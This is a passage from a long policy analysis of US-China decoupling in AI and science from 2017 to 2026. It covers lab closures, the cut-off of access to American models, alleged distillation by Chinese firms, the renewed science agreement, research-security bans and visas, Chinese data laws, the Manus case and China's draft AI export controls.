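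Some investors had left before these rules became law. Sequoia Capital, a leading Silicon Valley investment firm, announced in June 2023 that it would separate from its Chinese business. It said running the businesses together had become too complex and caused confusion over the brand. Congress was examining American investment in Chinese AI at the time, so political pressure probably contributed.

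### Why companies closed or moved their laboratories

Google's Beijing AI centre was in difficulty within two years of its announcement. Its director, Fei-Fei Li, returned to Stanford in 2018. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, the most senior American military officer, told the Senate that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese armed forces. Google replied that it did not work with the Chinese military. The centre then largely dropped out of public view, and Google did not explain why in detail. Political criticism is a likely reason, but Li's departure and Google's lack of a consumer business in China may have mattered as much.

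Microsoft kept its Beijing laboratory open but moved some staff out of China. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that the company was arranging visas to bring some of its top AI researchers from Beijing to Vancouver, because managers feared that Chinese companies would hire them or that officials would harass them. Microsoft confirmed only that it was opening a laboratory in Vancouver. In May 2024 it offered 700 to 800 staff in China, mostly cloud computing and AI engineers, a transfer to the United States, Ireland, Australia or New Zealand. It called the transfers optional and a normal part of running a global business. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, linked the offers to Washington's tightening controls. The Biden administration had recently proposed requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers who train large AI models, which gave Microsoft a reason to have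 fewer cloud and AI engineers in China.

Microsoft Research Asia survived and opened branches in Tokyo in 2024 and Singapore in 2025. With those branches and the limits on what it can study and whom it can hire, it depends less on Beijing than it did when Kaiming He's team worked there.

IBM closed its Chinese research laboratory, which dated from 1995, in early 2021. In August 2024 it also closed its Chinese development laboratories, cutting more than 1,000 jobs. An executive told staff that IBM's infrastructure business in China was shrinking and that the work would move elsewhere. This explanation is believable, since IBM's revenue in China had fallen by almost 20 percent in 2023. But IBM lost customers partly because Beijing had told state-owned companies to replace foreign software, so Chinese policy probably mattered more in its case than American export controls.

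Amazon closed its AI laboratory in Shanghai in July 2025, after about seven years. The laboratory had built a widely used free software library for neural networks that work on graphs, such as maps of who buys what. Wang Minjie, a scientist there, wrote on social media that Amazon was dissolving the team because of "strategic adjustments" amid tensions between the two countries. Amazon said only that it had made a difficult business decision to cut jobs in several teams. Both explanations may be true, since Amazon was also cutting jobs in other countries.

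### Closing access to American models

American AI companies also stopped serving Chinese customers, although no export rule required most of them to. OpenAI had never officially offered its models in China, but many Chinese developers used them through its programming interface, which lets other software send questions to a model. In June 2024 it told these users it would block their traffic from 9 July. It said it was enforcing its existing list of supported countries but did not explain why China was not on it. Security concerns and pressure from Washington are plausible reasons. Alibaba, Baidu and others quickly offered to help the developers switch to Chinese models.

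In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred any organisation more than half owned by companies from China or another country where it does not offer its services. The rule applied wherever the organisation operated, so a Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore lost access. Anthropic's stated reasons were that Chinese law can force companies to share data with the state, and that Chinese companies could use its models to help the armed forces or to train competing models. It also had a commercial interest in preventing its models from being used to train competing ones.

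Training a model on another model's answers is called distillation. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competitors, but it is unclear whether doing so breaks any law or only the contract.

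In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. That September, in material published with their paper in Nature, DeepSeek's researchers replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but that the web pages used to train the underlying model might have contained text written by other AI models. OpenAI has not published evidence that would settle the matter. In February 2026 it told a House committee that people at DeepSeek were still getting around its access restrictions by routing requests through third parties.

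Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on internet addresses, account details and information from other companies. None of the three immediately responded to journalists' questions.

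Outsiders cannot check the attribution without Anthropic's records. Even if it is right, the benefit to each company is uncertain. Developers refine models on sets of good examples that are much smaller than the original training text. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples at one stage of training R1, so its alleged 150,000 exchanges could be a real help if the answers were good. They could not replace the rest of the work, which included training on trillions of tokens of text.

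### Preserving a lead or speeding self-reliance

Supporters say the controls keep the United States ahead. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) that the November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". Some of the best evidence comes from China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The applications to ship 3.4 million chips in six months also suggest a severe shortage, even if exporters asked for more than they expected to sell.

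Huang has long argued that the controls hand the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers. In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Nvidia stood to earn billions from sales to China, but events there partly support Huang's argument. When Beijing let in the first H200s that summer, domestic chips had already taken much of the market (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

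China wanted its own chip industry before the controls existed. It set up a national fund for chipmakers in 2014 and launched Made in China 2025 a year later. But companies such as Tencent had little reason to buy slower Chinese chips while they could get Nvidia's. The controls gave them a reason, which probably sped up self-reliance. Selling the H200 did not reverse this, because Beijing now limits American chips even when Chinese companies want them.

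The chip controls can cause a shortage in China now and help create a stronger competitor later. How long the shortage lasts depends heavily on China's ability to manufacture its own chips. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let the company sell them to China. SMIC makes Huawei's processors with older machines, which takes more steps and wastes more chips.

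## The dispute in Washington over research ties, 2023 to 2026

The chip controls did not restrict open research, but by 2023 many in Congress thought it should be restricted too. The first major dispute was over the 1979 Science and Technology Agreement (STA), whose latest five-year term ended on 27 August 2023.

### A lapse and a narrower renewal

In June 2023, Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican who then chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and nine colleagues urged Secretary of State Antony Blinken to let the U.S.-China Science and Technology Agreement expire. A Chinese surveillance balloon had crossed the United States that February, and the lawmakers pointed out that American and Chinese weather agencies had launched research balloons together under the agreement in 2018.

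Critics also had stronger arguments. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2017 American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents tied to projects under the Science and Technology Agreement, which China had commercialised with no commercial benefit to the United States. China had also reportedly withheld influenza strains that American vaccine makers needed. Both complaints are mainly that China gave too little in return, which a better agreement could in principle fix.

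The State Department chose to renegotiate the US-China science and technology agreement. It extended the existing agreement for six months in August 2023 and again in February 2024, the South China Morning Post reported, but the talks ran past the second deadline and the agreement lapsed on 27 August 2024. Fourteen Republican lawmakers asked Secretary of State Antony Blinken to delay a renewal. Denis Simon, a specialist on Chinese science, told China Daily (2024) that more than 90 percent of the projects since 1979 had involved no threat.

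The two governments signed a five-year extension of their science and technology agreement in Beijing on 13 December 2024, about five weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. They backdated it to 27 August, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024), so it runs until August 2029.

### What the new text covers

The new agreement covers only basic research between government agencies. McKenzie (2024) reported in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* that it excludes work on critical and emerging technologies. These include AI and quantum computing. The agreement still covers joint projects on earthquakes or influenza, but probably not projects on machine learning methods.

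Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy compared the agreement's old and new texts in CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*. The old text encouraged contacts between universities, and Chinese officials read it as official support for all scientific cooperation. American officials had always thought it governed only their own agencies. The new text adopts the American reading and drops the social sciences and humanities. Seligsohn and Kennedy were unsure whether this would change how Chinese institutions treat American partners.

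American negotiators also wanted protection for scientists working in China. Under the new text, neither side "should arbitrarily detain, harass, abuse, or coercively threaten" anyone over joint work, or stop them from leaving the country. An annex on data commits both sides to share "complete and timely data" from joint projects, which addresses another old complaint, that Chinese partners received more than they shared. Agencies must review the scope of each project, and the two governments are to set up a binding way to settle disputes, including those over intellectual property.

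The strength of these terms is open to question. Simon and Wagner write that American researchers must be guaranteed access to Chinese sites, data and instruments in proportion to the access Chinese researchers get in the United States. But the passage on access that Seligsohn and Kennedy quote only obliges each side to use its "best efforts", and the clause on detention uses "should" where a firm obligation would normally use "shall". An American agency whose Chinese partner withholds data could cite the agreement when it complains, but its most effective response would still be to stop the project.

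### Little new work

There is little public sign of new projects under the renewed agreement. The text came out in April 2025, and Seligsohn and Kennedy wrote soon afterwards that cooperation between the two governments remained "highly constrained". They blamed the agreement's narrower scope, growing export controls on both sides and cuts to American science budgets. Simon and Wagner are more positive about earthquake research, where the US Geological Survey and its Chinese counterpart have a long partnership, but they do not name a project that began because of the renewal.

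In May 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN tried to show in *Shifting tech landscape* that scientific exchange was continuing. Its examples were seminars, school visits and a programme for students from Yale and Renmin University, none of which was a research project under the STA. Trump and Xi met in Beijing that month and in Washington in September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the eight points agreed at the second meeting. They include a dialogue on AI and two giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo, but nothing on the STA.

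### The Select Committee's case for restriction

By the time of the renewal, the Select Committee had moved on to university research, which matters far more to the partnership. It argues that American taxpayers are paying for research that strengthens an army they may one day have to fight. *CCP on the Quad*, published with the House education committee in September 2024, described academic partnerships as cover for "a sophisticated system for transferring critical U.S. technologies and expertise". Committee members argue that a Chinese university's civilian status offers little assurance because of military-civil fusion. They also argue that publishing the results does not remove the danger, because the Chinese partner also learns how to do the work, often alongside some of the best people in the field.

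The committee supported this with counts of papers. In 2025 it extended those counts in two reports, *Fox in the Henhouse*, on the Defense Department, and *Containment Breach*, on the Energy Department.

| Report | Agency that funded the work | Period | Papers with a Chinese partner | Papers with a partner tied to China's defence sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CCP on the Quad* | Defense | about ten years | more than 8,800 | more than 2,000 |
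| *Fox in the Henhouse* | Defense | June 2023 to June 2025 | about 1,400 | more than half |
| *Containment Breach* | Energy | June 2023 to June 2025 | more than 4,300 | about half |

The committee's staff looked for papers that acknowledged money from the agency and listed an author at a Chinese institution. They checked whether the institution belonged to what they called China's defence research and industrial base. That category covers far more than military laboratories, because many large Chinese universities do some defence work. The share of Pentagon-funded papers involving such institutions rose from under a quarter in the first report to over half in the second. The rise was so large and so quick that it probably owes more to how the staff classified institutions than to any change in who was working together.

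The committee said that the 1,400 papers drew on some 700 Pentagon grants worth more than $2.5 billion, or about $3.6 million per grant. The $2.5 billion is the full value of every grant that a joint paper mentioned. Grants of this size usually pay for several people and many papers, so the amount spent on the joint work was certainly much smaller. The two 2025 reports together cover about 5,700 papers over two years, when American and Chinese researchers were writing roughly 45,000 joint papers a year. That is about 6 percent of the total, and the share is lower if papers funded by both agencies are counted only once.

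Some individual cases are hard to defend. In one, researchers at Arizona State University and the University of Texas used Navy and Army money to study decision-making under uncertainty with colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Beihang University. The subject has uses in electronic warfare. Beihang is one of China's main military aerospace universities and has been on the Entity List for years. Even if the paper was open and legal, it is reasonable to ask why the Pentagon was paying for it.

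Universities replied that the committee had misdescribed their work. Georgia Tech said its joint institute in Shenzhen with Tianjin University taught students, conducted no research and sent no federal money to China. The University of California, Berkeley, said its researchers took part only in work with publicly available results. Both were leaving their joint institutes in China anyway. Georgia Tech said Tianjin University's place on the Entity List had made the partnership untenable. The University of Michigan ended its joint institute with Shanghai Jiao Tong in January 2025, after pressure from the committee's new chairman, John Moolenaar.

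Berkeley relied on the fundamental research exclusion in its answer. This is a good response to the charge that secrets leaked, but it does not address the committee's point about training. The universities could have argued that American students and professors also learned from these partnerships, which is now the stronger argument in several fields.

### The case for managed openness

Simon and Wagner made that argument in November 2025 for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a less military foreign policy. Simon used to help run Duke University's joint campus in China, and Caroline Wagner has studied scientific collaboration for decades. They accept that some research is too dangerous to share, but they object to an atmosphere in which universities treat every Chinese contact as a risk because nobody has told them which contacts are risky.

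They call their alternative "smart openness". Federal agencies would sort research subjects into three lists and revise them every year:

- green, for low-risk subjects such as climate observation and much of medicine, which researchers could pursue freely once they had registered the project;
- amber, for subjects such as some machine learning and advanced composites, which would need an expert panel's approval and extra safeguards;
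- red, for subjects such as hypersonic weapons and the most advanced chipmaking, which would be off limits.

Before starting a project, researchers would register it in a secure government database, listing the partners, funding sources and a plan for the data. They could not draw on their grant without a registration number. They would also record what each side contributed, in hours of instrument time or size of data sets, so that an unequal exchange would show up early.

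The proposal is stricter than the system it would replace in one respect, because most university researchers have never had to register a joint project with anyone. The amber safeguards also include a technical review of about 14 days before publication, in which reviewers could suggest cuts. If those suggestions became binding, the work might fall outside the fundamental research exclusion, and an American professor might then need an export licence to discuss it with a Chinese partner. Simon and Wagner do not address this problem, although careful drafting could probably avoid it.

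Their main reason for keeping ties is that the United States is losing sight of leading Chinese work. By their figures, China now produces more than a quarter of the world's scientific papers, almost twice the American share, and Chinese scientists are publishing more of their work in domestic journals, mostly in Chinese. Someone who works with a Chinese laboratory also hears about the failures and half-finished results that papers leave out. They add that Americans often learn more about China's abilities from such contact than from intelligence gathering.

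The first part of this is persuasive, because the Lop Nur visits showed how much Americans could learn in person. The comparison with intelligence gathering is much weaker, because Simon and Wagner offer no measure of either. Most Chinese research of international interest still appears in journals that Americans can read, and translation software has made the rest easier to follow. Americans probably lose mainly early and informal knowledge, which is valuable but very hard to measure.

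Simon and Wagner also point out that Chinese science kept improving after joint work declined. They take this as evidence that critics exaggerate how much China gained from the United States. The trend supports that view for Chinese science as a whole, but a few partnerships could still have helped a particular weapons programme a great deal.

### Disclosure and talent programmes

Meanwhile, the rules for scientists with federal grants became clearer and stricter. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 told agencies to standardize the information they collect about foreign posts and funding, and they have since adopted common forms. Applicants must list all their research support, foreign and domestic, and certify that the list is complete. The scientists whom NIH investigated in 2018 had often faced vague questions. The clearer rules leave applicants less excuse for an omission and would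 make a false answer easier for prosecutors to prove.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 banned anyone in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" from federal research grants. To meet the definition, a programme must offer pay, laboratory funds or some other benefit in return for something improper, such as handing over intellectual property without permission, hiding the arrangement or signing a contract that the scientist cannot leave. Its sponsor must also generally be based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea or appear on a government list. The law exempts ordinary scholarly activity such as open publication and conference talks. The definition would usually cover a part-time professorship of the kind that Thousand Talents used to offer.

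In 2025 NIH barred researchers in China from its controlled databases of human health and genetic information, and stopped American scientists from passing grant money to any foreign partner. In July 2026 the CBS News article *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities* reported a State Department campaign against universities that accept money from foreign organisations on government watch lists.

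### The Pentagon's list

The largest change in 2026 was in how agencies use lists of institutions. Section 1286 of a defence act passed in 2018 requires the Pentagon to name foreign institutions that it links to improper technology transfer or similar activities. For years, officials mostly used the list to decide which applications to examine more closely. Since fiscal year 2026 began in October 2025, the Pentagon has been unable to fund fundamental research with any listed organisation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon scrutinizes US university ties to China, Russia, Iran*.

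In July 2026 the National Science Foundation replaced case-by-case approval with a complete ban on work with restricted institutions and their employees, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*. Later that month the Pentagon expanded its list to 130 institutions, 88 of them Chinese. The additions included Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of China's best civilian universities, extending the restrictions beyond schools with obvious military links, according to Frontado (2026) in *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China’s top civilian universities*. China's commerce ministry said Washington had "politicized, weaponized and instrumentalized" research, according to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026).

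These bans reverse President Reagan's 1985 policy of leaving unclassified fundamental research as free as possible. For scientists with Pentagon or National Science Foundation money, a partner's employer now matters more than whether they will publish the results. The export rules have not changed, so a professor with private funding can still publish open research with someone at Fudan, but few American laboratories can do without federal money.

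In August the Pentagon ordered 30 universities, including Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, to review all their links with listed institutions and report within two weeks. On 19 October it announced that the audits had ended more than 80 collaborations, an average of fewer than three per university. Moolenaar welcomed the result in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar: Pentagon Research Security Audits Protect U.S. Technological Dominance* (2026). *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reported that universities stood to lose federal funding if they did not comply. This gave them a strong reason to end harmless partnerships as well as dangerous ones.

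### The SAFE Research Act and the China Initiative

Moolenaar had wanted Congress to go much further. His SAFE Research Act would have denied federal science funding to anyone who worked with a person affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity" in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Co-writing a paper or supervising a graduate student would have counted. The bill also covered the previous five years, so a scientist could have lost funding over a paper that was acceptable when it was published.

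The House included the measure in its annual defence bill in September 2025. University associations and many scientists objected, and negotiators from the two chambers left it out of the final act that December. In June 2026, *Bill to defund U.S. universities with CCP ties gains momentum in Congress* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported growing support for another bill, which would defund universities with links to the Chinese Communist Party. The next defence bill is an obvious place for such a measure. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) noted that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by October. Congress had not finished the bill by early December.

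Attempts to bring back the Justice Department's China Initiative have also stalled. In September 2024 the House voted 237 to 180 to create a "CCP Initiative" with much the same purpose, but the Senate never took up the bill.

### Student visas

The administration's policy on Chinese students has been less consistent. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" their visas, especially those of students who had Communist Party connections or were studying in critical fields. In August Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome, more than twice the number then in the country. Proclamation 10043, the 2020 ban on graduate students from institutions tied to military-civil fusion, has stayed in force. Consular officers also check applicants' social media accounts and examine Chinese applicants in critical fields more closely.

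Two newer measures would apply to foreign students of every nationality. In July 2026 the government issued a rule limiting them to fixed stays of at most four years, although many American doctorates take longer. A federal court blocked the rule nationwide on 14 September, before it took effect, according to the Chinese news site Chinaqw (2026). People's Daily reported that it was still blocked on 4 December. In October the Department of Homeland Security proposed charging universities $70,000 for each graduate who joins Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign students work in the United States after their degree. If the fee takes effect, it could close the usual route for Chinese graduates to stay in American laboratories.

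The Institute of International Education's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (2026) reports 254,458 Chinese students in the 2025/26 academic year, 4 percent fewer than the year before. The peak was about 373,000 in 2019/20. Most of the decline since then was among undergraduates, whose number halved from about 148,000 to 75,000, according to *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低，美国科学界担忧不已* (2026) in the Chinese science magazine 知识分子. The number of graduate students, who do most of the research, fell by only about 17 percent, from 137,000 to 114,000.

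Research security alone does not easily explain that pattern, because the 2020 proclamation exempts undergraduates. The pandemic, the cost of an American degree and better universities at home probably account for much of the fall. The number of graduate students from India also fell more sharply than the number from China in 2025/26, by 34 percent compared with 5 percent. A survey of more than 800 universities found that total foreign enrolment fell by a further 9 percent in autumn 2026.

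### Facts that could settle the dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values. Someone who thinks public money should never reach a partner of the Chinese military will not change their mind because the partnership was productive. But much of the disagreement is about facts that the government could establish.

The most important unanswered question is what Chinese partners gained that they could not have got by reading the published papers. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on defence, studied foreign influence on research in 2019 and concluded that the scale of the problem was poorly defined. The Select Committee has since counted thousands of papers, but the count doesn't show what the partners gained. The Pentagon now has audit findings from 30 universities. It could publish, without names, how many of the 80 or so collaborations involved export-controlled technology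 or unpublished results. If most did, the committee's case would be much stronger. If nearly all were open projects on harmless subjects, the main effect of the audits was that American scientists lost their partners.

Researchers could also test Simon and Wagner's claim about lost visibility by using citations and shared software to measure how long American laboratories take to notice and use new Chinese methods. If the claim is right, laboratories that lose a Chinese partner should become slower to do so than similar laboratories that keep one.

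The July 2026 list restricted Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong but not some Chinese universities of similar quality. Researchers could follow scientists at both groups of universities, along with their American co-authors, and see whose work suffers more. Papers take a year or more to appear, so the first reliable answers are unlikely before 2028.

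## China's limits on data, people and technology, 2017 to 2026

Chinese rules could still end a project even when its American scientists kept their funding. Since 2017 Beijing has limited which data researchers may send abroad and which technologies companies may sell abroad, and it has reportedly discouraged some AI experts from travelling. Simon and Wagner attribute the decline in joint research to political tension, American fears of theft and espionage, and China's determination to rely less on foreign partners.

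### Scientific, genetic and personal data

The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires the operators of critical systems such as power grids to keep personal and "important" data in China unless they pass a security assessment. That law affected few laboratories, but rules that China's cabinet issued in March 2018 were aimed directly at research. If a foreign journal asks for the data behind a paper on publicly funded research, the Chinese authors must first give the data to their own institution. Institutions may not openly share data that involve state secrets or national security.

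Genetic data had caused disputes for much longer. In the 1990s Harvard researchers collected blood samples from villagers in Anhui province, and American regulators later criticised how the study had obtained consent. China issued its first rules on human genetic material in 1998, amid complaints that foreigners were taking Chinese genetic material out of the country. Under the stricter regulations of July 2019, a foreign institution needs a Chinese partner and usually government approval to collect samples in China, and the two sides must share any patents. Since July 2023 a Chinese institution has also needed a security review before it gives foreigners the genome sequences of more than 500 people, a threshold well below the tens of thousands that many genetic studies now use.

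The Data Security Law of September 2021 sorted all data into core, important and ordinary, with the strictest rules for core data, which bear on national security and the basic functioning of the economy. It left ministries and provinces to list what was important, and many took years to do so, so a hydrologist could not easily find out whether it was legal to send river measurements to Colorado. The law also forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or police force without permission. Without that permission, the Chinese partner in a joint project cannot lawfully give its records to American investigators.

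A separate law on personal information followed that November. Regulators relaxed the export rules in March 2024, exempting data from academic cooperation if they contain no personal or important information. Researchers may now also assume that data are not important unless officials have said otherwise. But anyone who sends sensitive information, such as health records, on 10,000 or more people abroad in a year generally needs a government assessment. The folic acid study of the 1990s covered far more people and would probably need one today if identifiable records went to the CDC in Atlanta, though not if the Chinese team anonymized them first.

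Officials have also restricted data by direct order. In January 2020 China's health commission told laboratories not to release information about the new coronavirus without permission. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, let an Australian colleague publish the first genome on 11 January, and the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the next day. Chinese scientists had shared the H7N9 flu sequences much faster in 2013.

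### Espionage law and the CNKI database

China's Anti-Espionage Law used to cover mainly state secrets and intelligence. A revision in force since July 2023 added "other documents, data, materials or items" related to national security and interests, without defining them. State security officers can inspect a suspect's phone and laptop, and the authorities can stop a suspect from leaving the country. On a joint project, a chemist who measures catalysts in Dalian faces little risk, but a researcher who interviews local officials or maps mineral deposits cannot be sure which notes are safe to take home.

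The revision probably did more to increase people's fears than to expand the state's powers. In March 2023, before the new wording took effect, Chinese authorities detained an employee of the Japanese drug company Astellas on suspicion of spying. American negotiators sought a clause against arbitrary detention in the renewed Science and Technology Agreement because of this kind of risk.

CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic work, told universities abroad that it would suspend their access to dissertations, conference papers, statistical yearbooks and census data from 1 April 2023, citing new rules on exporting data. Foreign subscribers kept access to most journal articles. Losing the dissertations still matters, because doctoral theses often describe methods and failed experiments that never appear in journals. The loss gives some support to Simon and Wagner's worry about losing sight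 of Chinese work.

### Reported limits on travel

In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. According to its sources, officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential work, or that Washington would detain them as bargaining chips. The officials were thinking of Meng Wanzhou, the Huawei executive whom Canadian police arrested at American request in 2018. The newspaper reported guidance rather than an outright ban. People who went anyway were told to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards.

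Two weeks later The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding the passports of some employees. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials had barred two founders of Manus, an AI start-up, from leaving China while regulators reviewed its sale to the American company Meta.

All three reports relied on unnamed sources, and Beijing has published no travel rule for AI researchers. The reports are still plausible because Beijing would not need a new rule. The law on state secrets already requires people with access to classified material to get permission before going abroad, and the 2012 law on entry and exit lets ministries stop any citizen whose departure might harm national security. Nobody outside the government knows how many people the limits affect. Even informal advice against travel can hurt collaboration, since many joint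 projects start with a conversation at a conference.

### Manus

The Manus case is much better documented. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. The company released Manus in March 2025, then became a Singapore company that summer and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought the company on 29 December for about $2 billion. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that the start-up was previously valued at $500 million.

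Chinese ministries began investigating Meta's purchase of a Singapore-registered start-up within two weeks. Rong (2026) recounts in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that in April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Rong also quotes a Fudan University institute that described the start-up as going overseas "bath-style", or washing off its Chinese origins first. The regulators evidently cared more about where engineers had developed the technology than where the company was registered. Beijing could probably enforce the order against a Singapore company more easily because Meta had its own business to protect and the founders were Chinese citizens.

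Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back. In August Manus told some users that it would delete whatever they had created since the sale. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called the reversal of such a prominent deal rare. By early September the founding team was running the company independently again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026), but the company's ownership was still unsettled, and there was talk of Tencent becoming the largest shareholder.

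Regulators can reverse a share sale, but Meta's engineers would still know what they learned in the months before the separation, so it made sense for Beijing to want control over the next transfer before it happened. New rules on Chinese investment abroad took effect on 1 July 2026, and the draft export controls followed in October.

### The draft controls of October 2026

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, two weeks after President Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, officials added content-recommendation technology to the catalogue. ByteDance then needed Beijing's approval to sell the algorithm that made TikTok valuable.

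On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 more technologies to the country's export controls: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The proposal would ban exports of 14 of them and require a licence for the other 26. The table gives the main AI entries as described by Rong, the Ministry of Commerce and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

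| Subject | Export prohibited | Export only with a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data"; the core technology of models that used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten |
| Agents | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents above set levels of skill, for example at planning tasks of 20 or more steps or coordinating 60 or more agents |
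| Computer security | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI that helps find software vulnerabilities |
| Chips | None | Design of AI chips with stacked components |

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the same as the one in the Biden administration's since-repealed control on trained parameters. Both governments also exempted models whose parameters anyone can download. Rong notes that DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks among the world's top ten but is exempt from the controls because DeepSeek has published its parameters. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, does not qualify for the exemption because it is closed.

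Foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface. The controls would apply when a company installs the model on computers abroad, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports. The ministry's spokesperson promised almost automatic licences for lower-risk cases, including new open-source releases, installation on a Chinese company's own cloud abroad, and joint research that uses foreign resources.

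The Chinese exemption covers only technology that is already public, while the American exclusion for fundamental research also covers results that a team still intends to publish. If a team in Shanghai wanted to send colleagues in Boston the unpublished parameters of a restricted model, the American rules might not prevent this, but the Shanghai team would need a Chinese licence. The promised fast track should make the licence easy to get if officials apply it generously. Work on AI-written malicious code would be harder to share because that technology is on the prohibited list, even though researchers in both countries want to know how dangerous it is.

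A temporary registration system began on the day of the announcement and lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. Before exporting a listed technology, a company must tell the ministry who will receive it, where, for what purpose and at roughly what price. Registration applies to selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad and transferring control of the company that owns it to a foreigner, as the Manus founders did. It also covers exports that were already under way. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is listed.

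DeepSeek and MiniMax had both completed registration within a week, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster and quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Neither company immediately confirmed this. If the report is right, the system is quick, at least for prominent companies that the government wants to succeed abroad. Public comments closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue had appeared by early December.

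According to Xinhua, the spokesperson said the revision was routine, was not aimed at any country, and was meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The entries on malicious code and software vulnerabilities fit that purpose, but the top-ten test looks more like a way to protect valuable technology, because a world ranking does not measure danger. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) noted that the draft came as the two governments were making progress in talks on AI safety.

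### Self-reliance and retaliation

Beijing often presents its controls as a response to Washington's. When the Biden administration issued its worldwide chip rules in January 2025, China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures", according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025). The timing of several Chinese controls on materials supports this account. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, in July 2023, for example, nine months after the American chip controls. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, writes that Beijing has increasingly used export controls as countermeasures since passing a general export control law in 2020.

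On 29 September 2025, the US Commerce Department extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later, China announced wide controls on rare earths and batteries. The Chinese trade scholar Cui describes this sequence in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) notes that a Chinese ministry spokesman cited both the American rule and the risk of diversion as reasons for the controls. The two governments suspended their measures that November.

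China's wish to depend less on foreigners is much older. A 2006 national science plan aimed to cut the country's reliance on foreign technology to below 30 percent by 2020. The 2014 chip fund and Made in China 2025 also came before the prosecutions and Huawei's listing. Chinese officials can answer that American restrictions go back further still. In 2015, for example, Washington stopped Intel from supplying chips to upgrade the Tianhe-2 supercomputer. A year later, China unveiled a faster machine built with Chinese processors.

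Washington therefore made China's existing policy of self-reliance more urgent. In October 2020, a month after TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, the Communist Party's leaders declared self-reliance in science and technology a strategic support for national development. Neither side's account explains the data laws well. The rules on genetic material began in 1998, and the Cybersecurity Law, which preceded the recent American measures, served the party's long-standing wish to control information at home.

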